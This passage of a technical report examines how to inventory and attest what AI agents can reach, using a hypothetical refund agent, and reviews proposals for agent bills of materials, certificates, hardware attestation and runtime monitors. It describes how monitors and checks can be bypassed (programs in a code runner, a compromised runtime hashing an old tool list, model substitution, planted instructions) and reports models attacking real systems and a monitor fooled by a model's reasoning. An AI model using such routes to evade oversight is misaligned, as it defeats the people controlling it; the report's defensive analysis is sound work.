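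| Origin of the document | Author, time, software version and signature | Also the moment at which the collector looked |
| Owner, purpose and importance to the business | The customer support department; refunds | The same, copied from the declaration |

The bill of materials is the better source for the last row, because inspecting a running system cannot show why the shop has an agent or who is accountable for it. An auditor also needs the declared values in the other rows to compare with the findings.

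Dutta and Moharir filled in AgentRiskBOM for 13 open-source agents, and for every type of agent, each section was on average more than 75% complete. They also compared formats on 16 kinds of information. AgentRiskBOM scored 14, an ordinary SBOM scored 1, and two formats for AI systems scored 1.5 and 2. The scores are a poor measure of quality because the researchers chose the 16 kinds, and most of them concern agents, which the older formats were never meant to describe. But they do show that a company can't get this information from the lists it may already have.

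Dutta and Moharir's test of change detection is more informative. They made 33 changes to the declarations, such as adding a tool, removing an approval or switching off logging, and a program that compares versions found and correctly classified all 33. The program can catch a risky change before release, but only if the change appears in the declaration. If someone at the shop adds a token to the code runner's environment without updating the declaration, the program will find no difference. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the format depends on accurate declarations, and they expect attestation and monitoring to support it.

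Another proposal is the Agent Bill of Materials (ABOM), released with *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), which covers 116 papers. The ABOM has a machine-readable template and a program that checks whether a document fits the template. This check helps companies exchange documents in a common layout, but it cannot detect a false entry, and a declaration that omitted the write token could still pass.

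The number of parts in an agent is also a poor measure of its reach. Across all three products in AuthorityLens, a few programmable interfaces accounted for a large share of the possible outcomes, and the most important was the ability to run commands. One shell usually lets an agent do more than thirty narrow tools would, although a parts list with thirty tools can look far more worrying.

### Records of single actions

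A log can be much more exact than a bill of materials because it records actual calls and their arguments. For the kettle refund, a good entry would contain the order number, the amount, the rule that allowed the payment, the time and the result. Proposals for standard records of this kind include two drafts, Agent Action Capsule and Permit, at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. An IETF draft does not have the standing of a finished standard.

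An action log can show that a route was open, but not that the others were closed. A refused refund of $450 is some evidence that a check worked on that call. But the write token could go unused for a month, and if a program did use it, that use would appear in the database's log rather than the runtime's.

Logs also often contain too little to reconstruct an incident. Dutta and Moharir scored their 13 agents out of 100 on how well an incident could be reconstructed from the logs, based on what each agent logs, how long it keeps the logs and whether anyone could tamper with them. Coding agents had the highest average, at only 34.6, and agents that look up documents before answering had the lowest, at 21.0.

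Many agent logs also contain the model's reasoning, which can mislead a reader about the environment. In July, Anthropic wrote that its models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew that claim, writing that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. One model had disregarded considerable evidence that it was on the real internet.

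The same problem affected an automatic monitor that Anthropic tested on the logs afterwards. It would have missed the incident that worried the company most, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring. Anthropic did not test a monitor with a separate record of the machine's network connections, which might have done better because it could have checked the model's reasoning against that record.

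### Whether checking every call makes the list unnecessary

Some engineers would skip the inventory of possible effects and instead check each call before it runs. This approach has strong advantages. A check can use the actual arguments and the current policy, and it can stop a bad call, while an inventory stops nothing and starts going out of date as soon as someone writes it. If the shop's policy engine refuses every improper refund, the number of ways the agent might attempt one seems unimportant.

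The July incidents provide evidence for this view. Anthropic tested several kinds of automatic check on the logs, and its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. The safeguards shipped with one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and the checks in Claude Code's Auto mode would have blocked two. Anthropic ran these tests itself on incidents it already knew about, but they suggest that checks would have prevented real harm even with the internet connection left open.

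A check covers only the calls that pass through it. Chen and colleagues state the general rule in terms of their minimal groups, where blocking one route changes nothing if the same parties can produce the same outcome by another. OpenCode's Plan mode, for example, restricts file editing but removes none of the 537 outcomes. Gemini CLI's reviewing model examines nearly everything the assistant does, but 11 outcomes are complete before any request reaches it.

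The shop has a larger gap, because programs in run_code bypass its gateway. A policy engine's log there would contain no refusals or suspicious calls, and a manager might conclude from that that the agent was behaving well.

Chu makes the broader claim, presented as a theorem about agents divided into seven layers, that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. The measured cases point in the same direction and are better evidence, because the theorem depends heavily on how one defines the layers and what counts as confined to one of them.

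Putting a policy engine in each service, as Schwartz proposes, is a better design than putting one at the gateway, but the shop still needs the list. It has to know which resources need a check and which credentials each one accepts. If it believed that the refund agent could only read orders, it would have little reason to add a check for that agent at the order database.

Checks also need a statement of intended reach because access can be unexpected only if someone has stated which access to expect. Anthropic's new monitor looks for, among other things, a model that "unexpectedly obtains internet access", and Anthropic wants every monitor of this kind to have the scope of the exercise as an input. In Irregular's environment, the instructions to the models stated the intended access, but no one compared them with what the machine could actually reach. A check on individual calls would have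 made that comparison only after a model had tried to connect.

A shop with limited time should look for routes before it buys a policy engine, because the routes it finds determine where the engine has to go. It will still need the engine afterwards. The refund agent is supposed to issue refunds, so refunds will stay on any accurate list of its effects, and only a check on each call can distinguish a refund for the broken kettle from one for a stranger's order.

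## What the snapshot should contain and how two people can reproduce it

A shop that only wants to close unwanted routes can keep its list of them in any form. An insurer who wants to compare October's list with November's, or the shop's list with an auditor's, needs fixed contents and a fixed layout. The snapshot should have these fields:

| Field | Why a reader needs it | Already proposed? |
|---|---|---|
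| Agent and runtime, with versions | An update can add a tool or drop a check | Yes |
| Model and version | The model is a link in most routes, and replacing it changes how likely each effect is | Yes |
| Time | Access can change within minutes | Yes |
| Collector, its version and the rules it applied | Collectors with different rules can find different effects | Partly; the rules are new |
| Effects, each with its privilege entry | Tool names do not show what can happen | Partly; proposals list tools and limits |
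| Route to each effect | It shows which link the shop could cut | Partly; proposals cover authority that one party hands to another |
| Kind of evidence for each value | Reading a setting is weaker evidence than trying a call | New |
| Routes that the collector tried and found closed | Without them, a missing effect may only mean that nobody looked | New |
| Coverage statement | It shows what the collector could not see or did not check | New |

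The fields marked "new" are this report's additions, based on what went wrong with the refund agent. None of the proposals described below contains them, and nobody appears to have tried them in practice.

### What existing formats already record

Existing formats cover identity best. Moloch, a software library for audit records, defines a signed structure with hashes of an agent's code, settings and instructions, along with a list of its tools and a description of the runtime. TRACE, a draft format described in *Agentic process evidence* (2026), combines the model's identity with a measurement of the runtime, the policy, a class of data and a hash of the log of tool calls. The IETF's *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, also a draft, covers the model's integrity, the origin of its training data and its data-access policy.

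Such a record could confirm that the shop is running the refund agent it meant to run. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a check that compares the model, the tools and a hash of the instructions with approved values before the model runs. So far the check exists only in a simulation, where it runs once per request and produces no signed report. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (Radanliev, Maple and colleagues, 2026) extends parts lists to the environment where software runs, including software versions, container details and changes over time. That would reveal a replaced library in the code runner, but the listed items do not include a token in an environment variable.

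Several proposals cover privileges in detail. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a signed token that names the tools an agent may call and the limits on their arguments. The token's holder can pass on only equal or narrower rights. The tokens in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) can also include a spending budget and the purpose of a transaction. *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* (Yakung, 2026) adds a hash of the human's original instruction, which would help an auditor check what the person asked for.

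All these tokens describe what someone granted. *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Huang, 2025) comes closer to describing what an agent can do, but its example lists tools only by name, such as "web_access" and "code_exec". The draft expired in December 2025, and no part of the IETF had adopted it.

For routes, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) has each party sign the rights it passes on, with the time and an expiry. An agent's authority is the rights shared by every set in its chain. This works well when each party passes authority to the next, but nobody passed the write token to the refund agent, so the token is in none of the sets. The paper guarantees that no action exceeds the agent's authority only for actions that go through its architecture, which a program in run_code can bypass.

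According to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), one hardware-backed report could cover all of an agent's tools if they are known before the session starts. The paper acknowledges that such a report would not reveal dangerous combinations of tools, so the snapshot must also include effects and routes. *Agentic process evidence* notes that a valid signature does not show that the signer included every relevant fact. The coverage statement addresses this weakness.

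### One complete entry

The evidence field can have three values. "Declared" means someone told the collector the value. "Policy" means the collector read the value in a rule, a setting or a service's list of permissions. "Probe" means someone made a harmless call to find out the value. The collector marks any value without evidence "not checked".

Here is how the snapshot might describe the refund agent's ability to change orders. The account and token names are invented.

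| Field | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Change an order | Probe: a program in run_code changed a test order |
| Configured value | Not permitted | Policy: settings page |
| Operation | Update | Policy: the database's grants |
| Resource | orders-db/orders | Policy: the database's grants |
| Scope | All customers and all years | Policy: the database's grants |
| Limit per call | None | Not checked |
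| Rate and total | None | Not checked |
| Identity | Database account orders_sync | Policy: the database's list of tokens |
| Approval | None | Probe: the change went through without a prompt |
| Expiry | None | Policy: the database's list of tokens |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, from a backup | Declared by the database administrator |
| Route | Model, run_code, token orders-db/token-7, network connection, order database | Probe: the same program used each link after the model |
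| Who can change the route | Anyone who can edit the code runner's environment | Policy: the shop's list of administrators |
| Closed routes | An update through query_orders | Probe: the database refused it |
| Not covered | Flaws in the sandbox; copies of the token elsewhere | None |

Attaching the evidence to each value prevents the reader from giving the probe too much weight. The probe changed one order that the shop had created for the test, so it cannot show that the agent can change every order. The evidence for that claim is the database's grants. The value for undoing the effect has the weakest support, because nobody tried to restore a backup.

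Recording the closed route also helps the shop. If someone later gives the account behind query_orders permission to write, the next snapshot will show that a previously closed route is now open. A list of only the open routes would show a new entry, but not that anyone had checked the route before.

### How two collectors can produce the same record

A snapshot is reproducible if two collectors that inspect the same state, with the same access and the same rules, produce the same record down to the last byte. If A and B are the collectors and s is the state, then:

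canonical(A(s)) = canonical(B(s))

Here "canonical" means a fixed way of writing down the findings. Reproducibility doesn't guarantee accuracy, because if both collectors lack the same rule, they will make the same omission and their records will still match.

JSON, a common text format for names and values, allows many ways of writing the same data. One program may put the scope before the operation, add a space after each colon or write a $200 limit as 200.00. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (RFC 8785), by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, sets out rules that remove these differences. A program that follows them leaves out spaces between items, sorts the names within each object and writes every number in one way, so 200.00 becomes 200. It then encodes the text as UTF-8, a standard way of turning characters into bytes. The RFC is informational, not an internet standard, but several open-source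 programs implement it.

JCS sorts names but keeps lists in their original order, so two collectors that found the five tools in different orders would produce different records. The snapshot format therefore has to prescribe an order, such as alphabetical by server address and then by tool name.

JCS also stores numbers with limited precision, which can change long whole numbers. The order number 9007199254740993, for example, would become 9007199254740992. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as text. JCS leaves accented letters unchanged. The letter "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by an accent, and the two look the same on screen but give different hashes, so collectors should copy names from the service and never retype them.

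Names need to be stable, too. If one collector calls a database "orders-db" and the other calls it "Order database (new)", their records differ even though the access is the same. The service's own permanent identifier is the best choice where one exists. Numbering the effects in order of discovery is a bad choice because a new first entry would change every later number.

The snapshot must not contain the write token, since anyone who read the snapshot could then use the token to change orders. The entry instead gives the identifier that the database lists for the token. A hash would hide a long random token, but if the secret were a short password, an attacker could hash likely passwords until one matched. The hash would also change whenever the shop replaced the token with an equivalent one, even though the agent's access stayed the same.

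Facts such as the time and the collector's name differ between two runs even if access does not, so they belong on a cover sheet outside the part that the collectors hash for comparison. The cover sheet contains the hash of the main part, and whoever signs the snapshot signs both together, so nobody can later put a new date on an old record. The rules and the coverage statement go in the main part. Two records that follow different rules should not appear identical, and without the coverage statement, a collector that never looked at the helper could produce the same hash as one that looked and found nothing.

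The main part should also leave out conversation text, which changes with every ticket and may contain customers' personal details. But it should state what kind of data the agent already holds and could disclose, such as "customer orders".

Moloch's structure lists the capabilities each tool requires, such as "read" or "write", but the signature does not cover that list, so someone could change "write" to "read" and the signature would still be valid. The signed bytes also include the time and keep the tools in whatever order the program added them, so two collectors would usually get different hashes for the same agent.

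The library also joins each tool's name and version without a separator, so "pay1" version 2.0 and "pay" version 12.0 both produce "pay12.0". The hash of the tool's code, which comes next, would normally distinguish them. In JSON, the field names and quotation marks prevent this confusion.

### What one changed scope does to the hash

Suppose the shop narrows the write token so that it covers only open orders, those the shop has not shipped yet. In canonical form, with most fields left out, the entry changes from the first line to the second:

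```
{"operation":"update","resource":"orders-db/orders","scope":"all"}
{"operation":"update","resource":"orders-db/orders","scope":"open"}
```

SHA-256, a widely used method for computing hashes, turns each line into 64 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. On average, the two results would match in only 4 of the 64 places, as two random strings would. The snapshot's hash would change just as much, because it covers all the entries together.

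An insurer who compares the hashes can tell that something changed, but not whether the agent gained or lost access. Renaming a server would look the same as giving the agent access to the payroll system. If the hash changes every week for harmless reasons, people will probably stop investigating the changes.

The snapshot should therefore come with a readable list of differences from the previous one. In this case, the list has one line: "Changing orders: scope narrowed from all orders to open orders." Listing new effects and wider limits first would help the reader find dangerous changes. A person needs to judge changes that neither widen nor narrow the agent's access, such as replacing an account that can read every order with one that can change a few.

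Any reader with both snapshots can produce this list without trusting the shop's version. The reader can use the hashes to confirm that the snapshots are the ones the shop signed.

### Credentials that stop working when the tools change

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) goes further and makes the agent's access depend on such a hash. It addresses agents that gain new tools while their credentials remain valid. For example, an agent certified to write and test code might later add a web browser from a plugin marketplace. The figures differ between versions of this preprint; those given here are from the second, dated March 2026.

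Each agent gets a certificate, an extension of the X.509 format that secure websites use. It has these fields:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Identity | The agent, and the party that certified it (its parent) |
| Public key | The key for checking the agent's signatures |
| Model | Provider, name and version |
| Skills manifest | Each tool's name, version, hash and permissions |
| Trust constraints | The most sensitive credentials allowed, how many further levels of sub-agents may exist, which models they may use and how often they may make calls |
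| Reproducibility commitment | How closely a second run of the model should match the first |
| Validity | Start and end times |
| Signature | The parent's signature |

The manifest hash combines all the tools:

H = SHA-256(canonical(name, version, hash and permissions of every tool))

For an open-source tool, the inner hash covers the source code. Zhou sorts the tools and writes them in CBOR, a compact binary format, rather than JSON, but the purpose is the same.

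When the agent asks to use a credential, a verifier first checks the chain of signatures back to a trusted root. It then recomputes H from the current list of tools and compares it with the value in the certificate. Finally, it checks that the agent may use credentials this sensitive and that nobody has revoked the certificate. If H has changed, the verifier refuses access until a person or organisation authorises the new set of tools. New messages and memories do not affect H.

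The certificates form a tree with people and organisations at the top. An agent can certify sub-agents but not people. Each sub-agent must have fewer levels of delegation left than its parent, and its other limits can't be looser than its parent's. For example, if the refund agent may have two levels below it, its sub-agent may have at most one, and that sub-agent's own sub-agent may have none.

The tree does not solve two problems already seen with the refund agent. It compares each sub-agent's call rate with the parent's but does not add up the rates of several sub-agents. It also does not stop the refund agent and its helper from leaking customers' data together, even though Zhou proves that agents working together gain no permissions beyond those in their own certificates.

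### Zhou's tests

The checks add little time to a call. On an Apple M2 computer, hashing a list of 10 tools took 5.1 microseconds and hashing 100 took 51.6. Checking a chain of five signatures took 164 microseconds. With a signed log entry, the total was about 0.62 milliseconds per call, while Zhou puts a typical MCP call at 50 to 500 milliseconds. In a test with five agents and real calls to Claude models, the checks added about 10 milliseconds to a run of about a minute.

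These timings start after the program has the list of tools. A full snapshot would take longer because the collector also has to query databases, look for credentials and test network routes. Recomputing a hash before every call adds little delay, but repeating the whole inspection that often would probably add much more.

Zhou then ran seven attacks against the five-agent system:

| Attack | What detected it |
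|---|---|
| Adding a tool | The tool was not in the manifest |
| Changing a tool's code | The manifest hash no longer matched |
| Using Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Sonnet 4 | The certificate named another model |
| Starting a sub-agent without authority | It had no valid chain of certificates |
| Delegating too deeply | The depth limit |
| Altering the log | A break in the chain of hashes between log entries |
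| Replacing the model's output with the attacker's text | Running the model again and comparing the outputs |

The system detected all seven and raised no false alarms in 90 runs without attacks. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.3%. Three comparison systems detected none of the attacks: one without controls, one with OAuth, and one with OpenTelemetry, a common way to record what software does. This is unsurprising because OAuth and OpenTelemetry do not check for changed tools or models.

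The wider set of 12 attack scenarios gives weaker evidence. Zhou tested nine only with unit tests, short programs that give the algorithm a bad input and check that it responds correctly. These tests show that the code follows its own rules, but not that it would resist a determined attacker. In two others, hostile text influences the agent, and the system can trace the damage afterwards but does not prevent it. The last, in which an agent's output contains a harmful link, requires running the model again.

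Running the model again also tests the snapshot's model field, which otherwise rests only on the provider's word. Zhou repeatedly gave nine models from seven companies the same prompts at temperature zero. On average, two outputs from Haiku 4.5 matched in 98.7% of characters, two from Kimi K2.5 in 16.9%, and two from different providers' models in 11.4%. The method can therefore recognise some models well but others poorly.

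In the seventh attack, Zhou counted any match below 85% as suspicious, and the attacker's text matched 0%. But honest outputs from Sonnet 4 matched each other in only 82.3% of characters on average, so that threshold would probably raise false alarms with that model.

If a suspected substitute passes n such comparisons in a row, Zhou can bound the share of similar prompts on which it would fail. At 99% confidence, the bound is:

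ε ≤ 1 − 0.01^(1/n)

After 100 passes this gives 4.5%. That is reassuring about general replacement, but an attacker may only need the model to misbehave when a ticket contains one rare phrase, and such tickets could easily fall within the 4.5%. In a separate test on small models that Zhou modified to add hidden behaviour, the comparison detected at least 90% in every set-up. The modifications also changed the models' ordinary answers, which made the hidden behaviour easy to find. Zhou acknowledges that stealthier methods may be harder to detect.

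### Changes that the manifest hash misses

For a closed-source tool, the manifest hash covers only the public description, which gives the tool's name, version, and input and output formats. If the vendor rewrites the code behind issue_refund, neither H nor the server's tool list changes, and the certificate remains valid. Zhou admits this limitation and suggests rerunning the task to detect changed behaviour, but rerunning issue_refund could pay the customer twice. A safer course is to mark the vendor's description as "declared" and have the payment company enforce its own limit.

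A second gap is that H does not cover credentials in a tool's environment. Suppose Zhou's system certifies the refund agent on Monday, and on Tuesday someone puts the write token in the code runner's environment. The agent can now change orders, but H stays the same because the agent still has the same five tools with the same code and permissions. The certificate should prevent this kind of silent gain in access. Zhou notes that a manifest can record an agent's ability to run code but cannot predict which code it will run, and recommends a sandbox or monitoring. A sandbox would not help here if it contained the token and allowed a connection to the database.

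Adding credential identifiers and network routes to the hashed part of the snapshot closes this gap if the collector finds them. Tuesday's token would then add an entry for changing orders, so the hash would differ from Monday's.

The check also depends on an accurate list of tools. In Zhou's privacy-preserving version, the agent computes the hash of its current tools. A compromised runtime could add a tool, hash the old list and still obtain access. The proof that a changed list produces a different hash does not prevent this, because the verifier never receives the changed list.

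Refusing access after any change also creates work. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools that change weekly needs about 520 certificate operations a year, and calls this negligible because each takes less than 100 microseconds. But if a person has to review each change, one agent requires ten reviews a week. Zhou suggests automatic renewal and certificates that accept a range of versions, such as any version 2 of a search tool. Both save work by letting some changes through without review. For a snapshot, it seems better to record every change and let the shop set a policy for which ones should block access.

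### Showing only part of the record

A complete snapshot would be very useful to an attacker. The example entry identifies the token, its location and the route from there to every order. It also reveals which vendors and models the shop uses, which might interest a competitor. These are good reasons not to publish the record, but the shop should still write it. An attacker who gets into the code runner can find the token without the snapshot, while the shop may never find it without one. The shop should also repair what it can before sending the record to anyone.

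The simplest protection is to give the full snapshot to an auditor bound by confidentiality and a summary to everyone else. The summary might state that the agent can issue refunds and read customers' orders but cannot change those orders. People who see only the summary have to trust the auditor.

With BBS+ signatures, the issuer signs all the values in a record together. The holder can later reveal some of them, with a mathematical proof that they come from a list the issuer signed, without revealing the rest. The shop could show an insurer the entry for issue_refund without naming its database. Zhou also describes proving a statement about a hidden value, such as that the model is one of two approved ones, without revealing which.

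In Zhou's tests, creating a proof that revealed 6 of 16 values took 14.7 milliseconds and checking it took 13.8, about 142 times as long as an ordinary check (about 0.097 milliseconds). The delay doesn't matter for a document that an insurer reads once a month. It would matter more if an agent had to prove its status on every call, but Zhou proposes using the private version only where organisations need to hide something from each other.

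The larger problem is that the insurer can no longer check the whole record. Six true entries do not show that the other ten are harmless, and one of those ten could contain the write token. The insurer also cannot repeat the reach calculation without the complete list. To prove that no entry allows order changes, the shop needs a statement about the whole record. The issuer could include one as a separate signed value, such as "effects that change orders: 0", and the shop could reveal only that value. The insurer would then have to trust the issuer's count.

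Publishing a separate hash for each entry would take less work, because the shop could later reveal an entry and let the insurer check its hash. But privilege entries are often easy to guess, so a competitor could hash likely entries in canonical form and look for matches. Adding a secret random value to each entry before hashing would prevent this, but two collectors would then need the same random values to produce the same hashes. The shop could keep a plain hash for the auditor, who reproduces the record, and give outsiders only the version with random values.

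## What a signature on the snapshot proves, and for how long

An insurer who receives a signed snapshot wants to conclude that the refund agent can do only what the snapshot lists. Checking the signature establishes much less, namely that someone with a particular private key signed this exact file. To reach the conclusion, the insurer needs five premises:

| Premise | What can support it | How it could fail at the shop |
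|---|---|---|
| The key belongs to the named signer | A certificate that ties the key to the signer, and safe storage of the key | Someone copies the key of the head of payments |
| The collector ran unaltered | Measurements signed by hardware, in part | A program in run_code edits the collector |
| The collector saw every route | Good rules, broad access and a search for omissions | The collector had no login to the helper's runtime |
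| It described each route correctly | Probes and the services' own lists of permissions | It copied "read-only" from a tool's description |
| Nothing has changed since | A recent inspection and prompt notice of changes | Someone adds a token ten minutes later |

Cryptography supports the premise about the key and, with suitable hardware, part of the premise about the collector. The collector's rules and what the shop let it inspect determine whether it found every route and described each one correctly. Cryptography can help date a signature, but it can't stop anyone from changing the agent's access afterwards.

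Suppose the insurer is 95% sure of each of the five premises. The chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25% (5 × 5%), so in the worst case the insurer can be only 75% sure of the conclusion. A stronger signing method would increase confidence in only one premise, probably the one that is already best supported.

*Predictable and Scalable Remote Attestation*, a set of slides by Alexander, Petz and colleagues about their attestation software, warns that theft of the signing key invalidates all attestation results and that a long-lived key is difficult to protect. Signing every hour makes the key harder to protect, because a program then needs constant use of it. It also means the head of payments vouches for files she has never read. The cover sheet should therefore state whether a person reviewed the snapshot or a program signed it automatically.

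### Attester, verifier and relying party

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, RFC 9334), the IETF's general design for remote attestation, calls the system that produces evidence about itself the attester. A verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision. In the example, the shop's runtime and its collector are the attester, an outside auditor is the verifier and the insurer is the relying party. The design leaves the content of the evidence open, so a capability snapshot can serve as evidence even though most of the document's examples concern devices.

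Birkholz and colleagues also divide the attester into a collector, which gathers evidence, and the part the collector inspects. The inspected part must not be able to alter the collector or use its signing key, because it could then forge evidence about itself. At the shop, this rules out running the collector inside the sandbox where run_code executes programs, since a hostile ticket could lead the model to write a program that edits the collector.

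The shop's evidence can reach the auditor in two ways. In the "passport" model, the shop sends its evidence to the auditor, receives a signed result and shows that result to the insurer. In the "background-check" model, the shop sends the evidence to the insurer, who forwards it to the auditor. The passport model suits the shop better because only the auditor receives the full snapshot.

### Proving that a snapshot is recent

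In March, before anyone put the write token in the code runner, the shop could have signed an accurate snapshot that listed no way to change orders. If the shop sends that file to the insurer in October, the signature will still be valid.

One remedy is a signed timestamp, which works if the insurer trusts the attester's clock. Another is a nonce, an unpredictable number that the insurer or the auditor sends with the request. The collector adds it to the cover sheet before signing. Since nobody could have known the number in March, a matching nonce proves that the signature is newer than the request. Birkholz and colleagues describe a third method, in which a separate service regularly sends both sides a new identifier. An attacker who delays these messages can make old evidence look fresh.

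The insurer also needs a way to match the auditor's result to its own request. The IETF draft *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (May 2026) describes two ways to do this. The relying party can create the nonce and send it to the verifier, or the verifier can include the nonce from the evidence in its result for the relying party to check.

A nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the facts it covers may be older. A collector could inspect the runtime at 3 a.m., save its findings, and add a nonce and a signature at 10 a.m. Birkholz and colleagues make the signer responsible for ensuring that old values are still fresh. If the insurer knows that the collector starts inspecting only after it receives a nonce, it also knows that the whole inspection took place between the request and the reply. To rely on this, the insurer needs evidence that the collector is the program it is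 supposed to be.

### What hardware can measure

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small piece of hardware, often part of the processor, that stores keys and records the software a computer starts. *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2026) argues that reliable attestation is hopeless without such hardware, because a compromised operating system could send a remote checker the same answers as an intact one.

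As a computer starts, each program hashes the next one before handing over control. The TPM adds each hash to a register:

new value = hash(old value followed by the new program's hash)

Programs can add to this TPM register but cannot set it to a value they choose, so its final value depends on every program in the sequence and on their order. The TPM signs the value with a key that never leaves the TPM unencrypted, and a verifier compares the signed value with the one expected for approved software.

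Newer processors from AMD and Intel offer a related method called confidential computing. They run a virtual machine in memory that the surrounding software can't read, and they can sign a hash of the image the machine started from. Thomas and colleagues point out that Linux inside such a machine is as vulnerable to hostile input as Linux anywhere else.

Both methods can support the premise that the collector ran unaltered. Alexander and colleagues also have the TPM release the signing key only if the machine started with approved software, so a valid signature is also evidence of a proper start. They note that an attacker can get around this by starting the machine without its usual access controls, copying the encrypted key file, and restarting with the approved software. The TPM will then unlock the copy for the attacker to use.

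Evidence from start-up becomes outdated because an agent's runtime may run for weeks without a restart. Thomas and colleagues therefore inspect the operating system again while it runs. Attestation slowed their test system, which filters e-mail between two networks, by about 1.3%. They analyse the problem as a game in which an attacker may alter a component and restore it before the next inspection.

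However often the inspection runs, it covers software on the shop's own machine, whereas many of the agent's permissions are stored elsewhere:

| Change | Does the hardware measurement change? | Does the agent's reach change? |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator lets the account behind query_orders write to the database | No | Yes |
| Someone adds a token to the code runner's environment | Only if the measurement covers that setting | Yes, if a network route exists |
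| The vendor rewrites its refund server | No | Possibly |
| The shop installs a harmless security patch | Yes, if the measurement covers the patched program | No |

The service that issued a token decides what its holder may do. The database can give the account behind query_orders write access without any file changing on the agent's machine, so hardware attestation can't replace checking the account's permissions in the database. Attestation is still worth having for the collector, which can then make that check.

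### Earlier attempts to attest behaviour

Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004), in *Semantic Remote Attestation*, objected that a signed hash certifies exactly which program is running, while people want to know whether the program obeys a security policy. Even the approved program may have a bug that makes it violate the policy.

They also objected that hashes are hard to manage. If users can install any selection of a program's patches, 20 patches allow more than a million different versions (2²⁰), each with its own hash. Someone would have to keep a list of the acceptable hashes.

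Their alternative was to trust a virtual machine, here meaning software that runs other programs and can watch or restrict what they do. Ordinary hash-based attestation would establish that the virtual machine was genuine, and the virtual machine would then check properties of the programs it runs and report the results to a remote party.

A prototype built from the Java virtual machine checked whether computers on a file-sharing network gave their own addresses in certain messages and whether the files they offered existed. Exchanging 5,000 messages took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds, with or without the checks. In a second trial, it tested the speed and accuracy of computers that volunteer to search for large prime numbers. The prototype did not run on trusted hardware, and someone had to write a separate check for each property.

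The shop could do the same for run_code. If a trusted runtime blocks every connection from the sandbox to the order database, it can attest to that restriction. The attestation would be stronger evidence than a search that found no route, because the restriction applies to any program the model might write. The method works less well for the helper's e-mail account, because the rules for that account are on a mail server the runtime doesn't control.

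### AEGIS and attestation every second

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a system that applies behavioural attestation to agents on supercomputers, where many users share files and machines. AEGIS is meant to detect an agent that has valid credentials but follows an attacker's instructions. Before a job starts, it needs a profile of what the agent may do, such as which folders it may open and which network addresses it may contact. A collector then monitors the agent's requests to the operating system to open files, start programs or make connections. Every second, the collector signs a bundle of evidence and sends it to a verifier, which compares the evidence with the profile and can slow, suspend or end the job.

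The researchers tested four attacks of their own. One hid instructions in shared data, and another left them in a temporary folder shared by several users' jobs. The third used a compromised tool, and the last had agents work together to move data out. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, with a median delay of about half a second. The delay fell to 0.05 seconds when the collector reported ten times a second and rose to 5 seconds when it reported every ten seconds.

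In the half second before detection, the agents sent out a median of 50 to 519 bytes, depending on the attack. Even 519 bytes is very little research data, but it is more than enough for a password or many kinds of access token. Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS doesn't prevent the first step of an attack.

The verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's capacity. Monitoring the agent added more overhead. In the worst cases, which came from artificial tests that repeated a single operation, opening files took 24% longer and reading them took 28% longer. AEGIS raised no alarms during 42 harmless actions, but with so few, the true rate of false alarms could still be about 7%.

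Like an action log, AEGIS records only what an agent did, so it can't show what the agent could have reached. Even if a program used the write token over an encrypted connection, the evidence would probably show the database's address but not whether the program read an order or changed one.

AEGIS also depends on assumptions much like those behind a snapshot. It assumes that the operating system's core and the collector are trustworthy, and Li and colleagues call its guarantee only as strong as the profile. If the profile's writer forgot to forbid an action, AEGIS does not treat it as a violation. A snapshot could help by giving the writer a list of routes to forbid, which AEGIS could then watch between snapshots.

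### Should the shop, its suppliers or an auditor sign?

Each possible signer knows something that the others don't:

| Signer | What it knows best | What limits its signature |
|---|---|---|
| The shop, which operates the agent | Its settings, its approvers and where it keeps credentials | It can't see inside its suppliers' systems, and a shorter list of effects may lower its insurance premium |
| A tool provider, such as the payment company | What its service does and what each token permits | It doesn't know how the shop combines its tools with others |
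| An outside auditor | Whether the evidence supports the entries | It sees only what the shop lets it inspect, and the shop usually pays it |

The payment company is the best source for the limits on the shop's payment token, because it enforces them. It could sign a short statement that the token allows refunds up to the original payment and expires on 31 December. The shop would attach this to the entry for issue_refund, and the insurer would no longer depend on the shop's description of the token. But the payment company doesn't know that the same agent can edit orders. Even if every supplier signed an accurate statement, nobody would have vouched for the agent's combined permissions.

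The shop therefore has to sign the whole snapshot, and only the shop can promise to report later changes. Its signature is a commitment rather than independent evidence. The same is true of the parent's signature on one of Zhou's certificates, which authorises a set of tools but doesn't show that anyone inspected what those tools can reach.

An auditor's signature is the most useful one to an insurer, if the auditor did more than check the shop's signature. In RFC 9334's terms, the attester (the shop) signs the evidence and the verifier (the auditor) signs the result, so the relying party (the insurer) needs to trust only the verifier. One careless auditor can therefore mislead every insurer that relies on the result. The auditor should state which entries it tested, which ones it accepted from the shop and what access it had.

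An additional signature on the same file adds evidence only to the extent that its signer inspected the system independently. If the shop's collector missed the write token and the auditor merely read the collector's output, both signatures cover the same incomplete record.

### Access that outlasts its use

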